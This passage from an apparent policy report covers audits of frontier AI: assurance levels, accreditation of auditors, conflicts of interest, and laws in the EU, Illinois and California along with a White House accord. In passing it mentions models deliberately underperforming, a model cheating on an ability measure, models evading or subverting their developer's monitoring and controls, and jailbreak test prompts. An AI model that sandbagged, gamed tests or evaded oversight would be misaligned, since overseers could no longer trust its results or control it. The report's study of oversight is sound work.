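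| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

An assurance level describes how much a reader can rely on an audit's result. It differs from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what a tester receives. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, and those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also try to catch deliberate deception.

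Conclusions can go out of date quickly, especially at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be to count as material.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that it tested a model without safeguards and found that it could not carry out a serious cyberattack.

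At AAL-1, the company gives the auditors a version of the model that it describes as free of safeguards, along with a signed statement that its staff tested the same version. The auditors run their own cyber tests. If the model refuses some of the tasks, they have reason to doubt that it is free of safeguards. If it refuses nothing and does badly, they can report that this version showed no serious ability in their tests, but they still don't know whether the company's staff tested it.

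At AAL-2, the auditors remove the safeguards themselves, read a sample of the company's test logs, rerun some of the tests and interview the staff who ran the originals. They compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They might discover that someone left a filter on, or that the company reported only its most reassuring runs. They could easily miss a more capable version that the company kept out of the logs.

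At AAL-3, the auditors can account for how the company used its computing power, so a large secret test would show up as computing time that matched no declared work. They can also inspect the model's internal activity for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. The company would have to corrupt the monitoring to fool them.

At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company's records may be fake. To check which model the company tested, they use hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of what it ran. They also take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Several teams work independently so that one compromised team can't hide a false claim on its own.

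For a claim like this one, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most valuable, because carelessness and selective reporting are likely to be more common than forged logs. The top level makes more sense when the parties have strong reasons to distrust each other. The paper's example is an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards.

### Which levels are feasible

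In January 2026, the authors considered AAL-1 already feasible and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in early and late 2027, respectively.

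The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These estimates may be too low for investigations of large groups of agents, since the computing credits for METR's six days at OpenAI cost about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit.

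The embedded assessments that began later in 2026 make AAL-2 look achievable. Apollo's project at OpenAI seems long and broad enough for an AAL-2 audit, but whether it qualifies depends on details such as whether Apollo can rerun OpenAI's own tests and read the records of OpenAI's release decisions.

### Certificates for people and firms

A label such as "AAL-2" is useful only if the auditor was competent to award it. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. He would build accreditation before any other part of the system.

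Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for individuals. The basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment. A firm would qualify for accreditation through its certified staff and quality controls. Governments could insist on accredited firms when they buy AI services for health or defence.

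People without certificates could still do limited technical work. This matters because, by the authors' estimate, only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. They also suggest training university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. If a firm lacks an expert in, say, biological weapons, it could hire a subcontractor, but one lead auditor would remain responsible for the whole audit.

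The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for its report on the AI auditing profession. Nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. They generally agreed that a government or national accreditation scheme should back it.

### A body that audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would give the job of supervising auditors to a new non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

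Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed, and an accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom soon followed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

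Firms that audit companies listed on US markets must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects a selection of each firm's past audits, and can fine firms or cancel their registration. It is a private body funded by fees from listed companies and securities brokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its rules.

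The AI version would likewise set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation for serious failures. To check an audit, it might have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. A government would give final approval to its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it hire people who can earn a lot at AI companies. Under the proposal, many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove members, to prevent the industry or a single government from controlling the body. Giving several governments this power may be the hardest part to achieve, because the US government seems unlikely to let foreign governments help choose the board of a body that can punish American firms.

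Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted criteria of similar detail. Brown calls the field "still the Wild West". An oversight body could punish an auditor for lying or ignoring a conflict of interest, but without accepted criteria it would struggle to show that an auditor had tested a model badly.

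The PCAOB also left listed companies paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when the board had existed for several years. Supervision may reduce the pressure on auditors to please their clients, but it doesn't remove the payments that cause it.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

If a developer pays a firm $1 million a year for an AAL-2 audit, the obvious danger is that the fee could depend on the result. A contract can easily prohibit such a fee, and a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum already does.

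But the developer also decides which audit firm to hire next year. A firm that reports a serious problem still receives this year's fee, but it may lose the next contract to a rival known for gentler reports. This pressure can exist even if nobody breaks a rule or mentions it. A dismissed AI auditor can also lose access to the developer's unreleased models, a loss that has no real equivalent in financial auditing.

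The Ada Lovelace Institute calls assurance second-party if the assessor has a contract with the company, and third-party only if there is no contract. Most outside evaluators who have tested frontier models before release would be second-party by that definition, although almost everyone, including Brundage and colleagues, calls both kinds "third-party".

Auditors can reduce their dependence on any one client by having many. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. To stay within 10%, a firm would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could also take clients other than frontier developers. They would keep auditing separate from consulting because of what happened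 at Enron, whose auditor was also its consultant.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. Even a $10 million contribution would cover about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate, so the fund would have enough money. However, companies would join voluntarily and could threaten to leave if they disliked the results. A company that rents its computing power instead of building data centres might also owe very little, because rent is not usually capital spending. A compulsory levy with a broader base would fix both problems, but it would need a law.

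Another option is for an insurer or a regulator to assign the auditor. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an accurate picture of the risk, so its interests are closer than the developer's interests to those of the public. But insurers care mainly about losses they have agreed to cover, and some are starting to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A regulator could consider those development risks too, but it might assign a friendly auditor to a company the government likes.

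Publicly funded auditors would not need the industry's money, but they would depend on politicians. CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for at most 15 AAL-2 audits a year if the agency spent it on nothing else. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

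Cooling-off periods, like those suggested for embedded evaluators, address the temptation to impress a future employer. They don't address bias from fees, and they shrink an already small pool of experts. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. The lead auditor could not own shares in the audited company, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs.

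Brundage and colleagues don't choose between the payment models. They call for urgent research and want progress by the end of 2026. AAL-3 depends on the outcome of that research, because at that level they require someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

Taking away the company's choice of auditor probably matters more than changing who pays. If an accreditor assigned an auditor for a fixed term and the company could not dismiss that auditor, the auditor would have little to fear from writing a critical report, even if the company paid for the audit. The company would need some protection against an incompetent auditor, such as a right to appeal to the accreditor.

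### Independent verification organisations

American lawmakers have mostly considered a lighter arrangement, in which a government licenses private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI systems. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the non-profit Fathom describes the version it has promoted for two years. In this version, the government chooses the safety outcomes it wants, licensed IVOs compete to verify them, and AI companies volunteer for verification in return for a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

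Several governments took up the idea in 2026. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of it in April, and that Connecticut's legislature then passed a bill for a pilot programme to be run by the state's consumer protection department. In June, two members of Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Fathom, CAISI would license IVOs to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risks under the draft. Large developers would hire the IVOs themselves (DLA Piper, 2026), so the draft would do little to solve the problem of developers choosing their own auditors.

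California has gone furthest towards a permanent scheme. On 9 September, the governor signed a law that gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Reasons for suspension include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a public register of AI auditors.

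The California law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. An early version of the bill gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. If a certified model caused harm, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later removed this presumption, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final text, an audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case.

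Leaving out the legal shield was probably the right decision while nobody can say what a good audit involves. Brundage and colleagues warn that offering a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. But without the shield, careless developers, who most need an audit, have little reason to volunteer for one. California's list of qualified auditors may be most useful for other rules, such as the Illinois law that will make audits compulsory.

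### Whether the field is ready

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. The government concluded that the market was "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of the last two, so it chose to start with professionals. A group of professional and standards bodies would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurance work requires, and list the information assessors need from companies. A certificate or professional register could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

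Part of the UK's reasoning doesn't apply to frontier AI. The roadmap covers more than 500 firms, whose services range from checking hiring software for bias to reviewing management procedures. It found that general requirements for such varied work would be hard to write. Requirements for a dozen groups that test frontier models for cyber and biological risks would be much easier to write.

More seriously, the roadmap warns that certifying a process can imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods as knowledge improves. Practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute much the same. One estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certificate in the older methods could soon be of little use.

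New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong. It requires companies that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit based on a single measure that compares outcomes between groups. A tool can do well on this measure and still be bad at identifying good candidates. Some practitioners thought the law was a useful start because it made audits normal. Others feared that weak standards would turn audits into a formality and damage auditors' reputation.

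Requiring auditors to use a particular measure is risky because the measure can become unreliable. METR's time horizon was among the best-known measures of AI ability, and an accreditor in 2025 might well have required auditors to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating later made it unreliable, and auditors who still had to report a single figure would have misled their readers.

The best reply to this objection is that an accreditor can assess auditors without prescribing their tests. Brundage and colleagues want goals that last and methods that can change. For example, a rule could require auditors to make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, but let them decide how. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends dividing certificates into separate modules, so that an accreditor could replace the module on agents without changing the others. Certificates could also expire after a year or two.

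This reply is convincing for the parts of an auditor's work that change slowly. Financial independence, honest reporting, careful records and secure handling of models will matter whichever tests auditors use, and most of California's reasons for suspending an IVO concern these things. The accidents at UK AISI and Irregular show that accreditors already have something useful to check. An accreditor could start with these parts of the work and add technical requirements as the science improves.

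The proposed system is less convincing on technical competence. A rule that requires a "serious effort" is easy to satisfy on paper, and the practitioners had a similar complaint about ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. One said that a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". The UK's national accreditation service is already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against this standard. To avoid the same weakness, an accreditor of frontier auditors would have to examine their work directly, for example by giving each applicant a model with a hidden ability that the accreditor knows about and checking whether they find it.

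## Rules that require outside assessors: the EU, Illinois and the White House accord

No scheme accredits frontier auditors yet, but three sets of rules already call for an outside assessor. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and the European Commission can test a model itself. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. Under a White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

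| | EU Code of Practice | European Commission's own power | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with a model that poses "systemic risk" | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | The six signatories |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The Commission | The developer | The developer |
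| What qualifies an assessor | Expertise, independence, information security | Expertise, and independence from AI providers | Expertise in frontier safety, and no financial interest beyond the fee | Nothing specified |
| What the assessor examines | The model | The model | Compliance with the law, including the company's own framework | Whether internal controls work |
| When | Before release, with two exceptions | When the Commission lacks information or suspects a serious risk | Every year from 2028 | No end date |
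| Who sees the report | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The Commission | The state and the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty | None of its own, but the AI Act's fines apply | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

### External evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those that could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model but does not require anyone outside the company to take part.

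That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

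Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. No authority checks these qualifications beforehand. The developer picks the evaluator and justifies the choice in a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

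A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full process. The new model must do at most negligibly better than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other change that would increase the risk. This exception is sensible for small updates, but it should rarely apply to a new frontier model, since developers usually release one because it can do more than the last.

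The Code also excuses a developer that looked early enough for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, but found none. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is more worrying because evaluators are scarce and some of the best are now busy inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that offers poor terms may also find that nobody wants the job. A public list of accredited evaluators would make the exception harder to abuse, because the AI Office could ask the listed firms whether the developer had contacted them.

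As a rough guide, the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would fall far short of that, though OpenAI also used other testers. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then study the model for longer, but the public already has it by then.

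### The Commission's power to test a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through an API (an interface that lets software send queries to the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

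A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer under Article 93 to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Neither Illinois nor the accord gives anyone a comparable power to remove a model because an assessor found it dangerous.

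The Commission is also the only assessor in the table that the developer has no part in choosing, so it has no incentive to soften its findings to keep a client. It can still face political pressure, and it still needs to find competent experts who are independent of the industry.

The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them, with powers to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Commission has used its testing power. The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access, and does not require it to announce an evaluation, so a first case could go on for some time before the public heard about it.

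An evaluation by the Commission would have legal force in all 27 EU countries, including for models from American companies. It would spare developers 27 national tests, and small countries would not each need their own cyber and biology experts. But this works because the member states have already given powers to a common institution. Countries outside the EU would have to agree on the tests and on what to do with the results.

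### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as close to the laws of California and New York, with the mandatory audit as its most notable addition.

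The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that its largest duties start on 1 January 2028. From then, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and its internal controls. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

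The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for recognising such abilities, its safeguards, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models.

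The company writes this framework, which limits what the audit can show. Suppose the company promises stronger filters for any model that breaks into at least 20 of the 40 programs in the earlier example, and a new model breaks into 26. The auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the result and added the filters before release. The law does not clearly require the auditor to repeat the test or assess whether 20 is a sensible threshold. If the company had raised the threshold to 30 beforehand and published its reasons, it could release the model without the filters and still pass the audit.

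Such an audit is still useful because a company that knows an outsider will read its records has a good reason to keep its promises. Even if the company's framework is weak, it is public, so others can criticise it. But the audit is narrower than an evaluation under the EU Code, in which outsiders test the model itself. Under the Illinois law, a company releasing a model must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that there were none.

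### Who can do the Illinois audit

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor access to what is reasonably necessary for the audit.

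These rules on independence are decent, and stricter than some existing arrangements. Accenture, for example, might not qualify as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois, because the two companies are partners in embedded evaluation. That would depend on whether the state counts the partnership as a financial interest, which the attorney general or a court may have to decide.

However, the developer chooses the auditor without needing anyone's approval and, as far as the law firms' summaries show, the state can object only afterwards. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no detailed auditing rules like those accountants use. Two auditors could disagree in good faith about how many test logs to read or whether to interview the safety staff, and both could say they had followed best practice.

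California may help fill this gap. Its criteria for independent verification organisations are due by January 2028, the month the Illinois duty begins. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California's companion law will also prohibit unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Illinois does not require auditors to be on California's register, but several of the companies Illinois covers have their headquarters in California, so they may choose registered auditors anyway. Virginia's legislators could consider their own licensing bill in early 2027. Without coordination, an auditor might need separate approval in each state.

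### What happens to the Illinois report

The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also describes the state as receiving the redacted version. Officials may therefore have to ask for the full report if they suspect that the company has hidden something important. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterward.

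Failing to have the audit done counts as a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that gives moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Few large developers would probably do so openly, since customers and the press would notice. But the penalty is too small to deter a company that is seriously worried about what an auditor would find. The law creates no private right of action, so injured members of the public can't sue under it.

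A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. If the first Illinois audit covers 2028 and ends that December, the public might not learn until January 2029 that a company broke a promise about a model in February 2028. By then, the model could be obsolete. The finding would come too late to affect that model's release, but it could still improve how the company handles its next one.

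### Four commitments at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four commitments:

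- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
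- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

This structure is familiar from banking and accounting, where a business unit manages its own risks, an internal team checks the unit, and outside auditors check both. It puts more weight on the company's organisation than on any single test of a model, with good reason. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. An evaluator who only sent queries to a model could not have discovered this, but an auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff might have, and could then have told the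 board.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

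Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that reducing the harm from AI requires legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Courts may impose liability anyway. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, under a law against unauthorised computer access. If a company ignored its auditor's warning before a similar incident, the victims' lawyers would want the auditor's report. This could make companies take warnings more seriously or prefer auditors who put less in writing.

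### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates. The White House published several on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

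The board's deadline is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and, as Stan notes, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. An early result is also unlikely because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. An auditor who arrives early could help by pointing out gaps in the draft standards. But one who helps write the standards would later be judging their own work, which was part of the problem at Enron.

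The board committee could likewise hold its first meeting before its auditor has found anything. It could then confirm that the company has hired people and made a plan, but could hardly know whether the controls work. A second deadline, such as mid-2027 for the first audit report, would make the commitment much easier to check.

The scope is also unsettled. The accord requires the outsider to assess internal controls, while the December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading a few policies to watching the models continuously. Companies could choose the narrower reading, and could also choose which models to include, since neither the summaries of the accord nor the December dates specify any. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators, so they may need to do little more than name one of those evaluators as their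 auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They know their systems best, and common standards would make audits easier to compare. But for now, the companies are writing the rules by which they will be audited, and no outside body can reject a weak draft.

### Auditors criticise the accord

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, and some of the clearest complaints about this come from firms that want the work. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

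Her example is a firm that agrees to test only a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. If major risks were outside that scope, customers could mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the same firm had helped design the controls, its judgement would be suspect even if it had tested everything. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, published methods, and a separate check on the quality of each assessment.

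Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, also calls for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects the public and protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less.

Both firms would benefit from the rules they recommend. Accreditation requirements would favour companies that already have it, and could keep out small research groups such as METR and Apollo, which know much more about frontier models than about formal audit procedures. Desai partly addresses this by saying that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both bring necessary skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

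Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the details of a scheme, such as which certificates would count, but it does little to weaken their criticism, which anyone can check against the accord's four commitments. Illinois shows that a few words can improve on those commitments. Two sentences requiring expertise in frontier safety and banning other financial ties would have addressed much of Desai's complaint, though not the question of who verifies the expertise.

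Desai thinks that if an auditor finds a serious cyber weakness and the developer disputes it, the auditor must be free to stand by the evidence, and the developer then decides whether to test further, fix the problem or restrict the release. So even with better auditors, the company would still make the final decision. The accord's board committee could overrule the managers, but the directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay.

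### How far the rules reach into training

None of these rules gives an outside assessor a right to receive intermediate checkpoints. The EU Code does require signatories to keep assessing a model while they develop it. They run tests at trigger points they set in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development. But the Code allows these tests to be "lighter-touch" and exempts them from its full rules on evaluation, including the rule on outside evaluators. A signatory can therefore test every early checkpoint with its own staff and bring in outsiders for the full assessment before release.

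The suggested 20 working days may lead developers to give assessors earlier access. A developer that doesn't want to wait a month after training ends has to start the outside evaluation on an unfinished version, as in the hypothetical timetable. But the developer would choose which version, and might prefer one that is nearly finished.

The Commission's testing power is probably of little use before release, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. After release, the Commission might ask for earlier versions of the model to find out when a dangerous ability appeared, but Article 92 doesn't mention earlier versions, and a developer could contest the request.

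In Illinois, the auditor works from a company's records and could see how it had handled its checkpoints, perhaps many months later. Some of the law's other duties apply earlier in development. According to LegiScan, the framework must cover risks from the internal use of models, and large developers must periodically send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, such incidents include a model subverting its developer's controls or monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this, which could happen with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

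The same text defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation. Developers don't have to send auditors a checkpoint before deployment, but this exclusion lets them do so without publishing the report that the law requires at deployment.

The accord has the broadest wording on this point, because its controls apply during training and an outsider is supposed to assess whether they work. An auditor could reasonably ask to see how a company monitors an unfinished model, and could try to get around that monitoring, as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic. This would have been valuable at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. But a company could instead offer its auditor only a description of the monitoring and a few interviews, and the four commitments would not entitle the auditor to more.

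## Joint tests by ten governments' institutes

Government testers from several continents have practised running the same tests together, although no worldwide body has testing powers like the European Commission's. The testers belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

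The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when its purpose also changed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the members now focus on the science of evaluation, to build trust in AI and support its adoption. They don't approve or reject models. The UK coordinates their work in 2026.

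### Three exercises

The members have published three joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models in the main tests |
| Subject | School maths, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, cyber skills | Agents' behaviour in nine languages, cyber skills |
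| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

The exercises were meant to improve testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers of *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or ready for release. The first two exercises used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the third also included closed models under code names. None of the reports describes a model as unreleased. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models, but not in these exercises.

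### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes exchanged code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted its final answers differently. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

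On the reading test, the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The American institute asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four worked examples, and 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and no examples. All three scores are correct, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British one is closer to what a casual user might get.

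### Harmful requests in ten languages

For the second exercise, the members translated 699 English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into nine other languages. This produced over 6,000 new prompts, although they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and people at the participating institutes judged the answers in the languages they knew.

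*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

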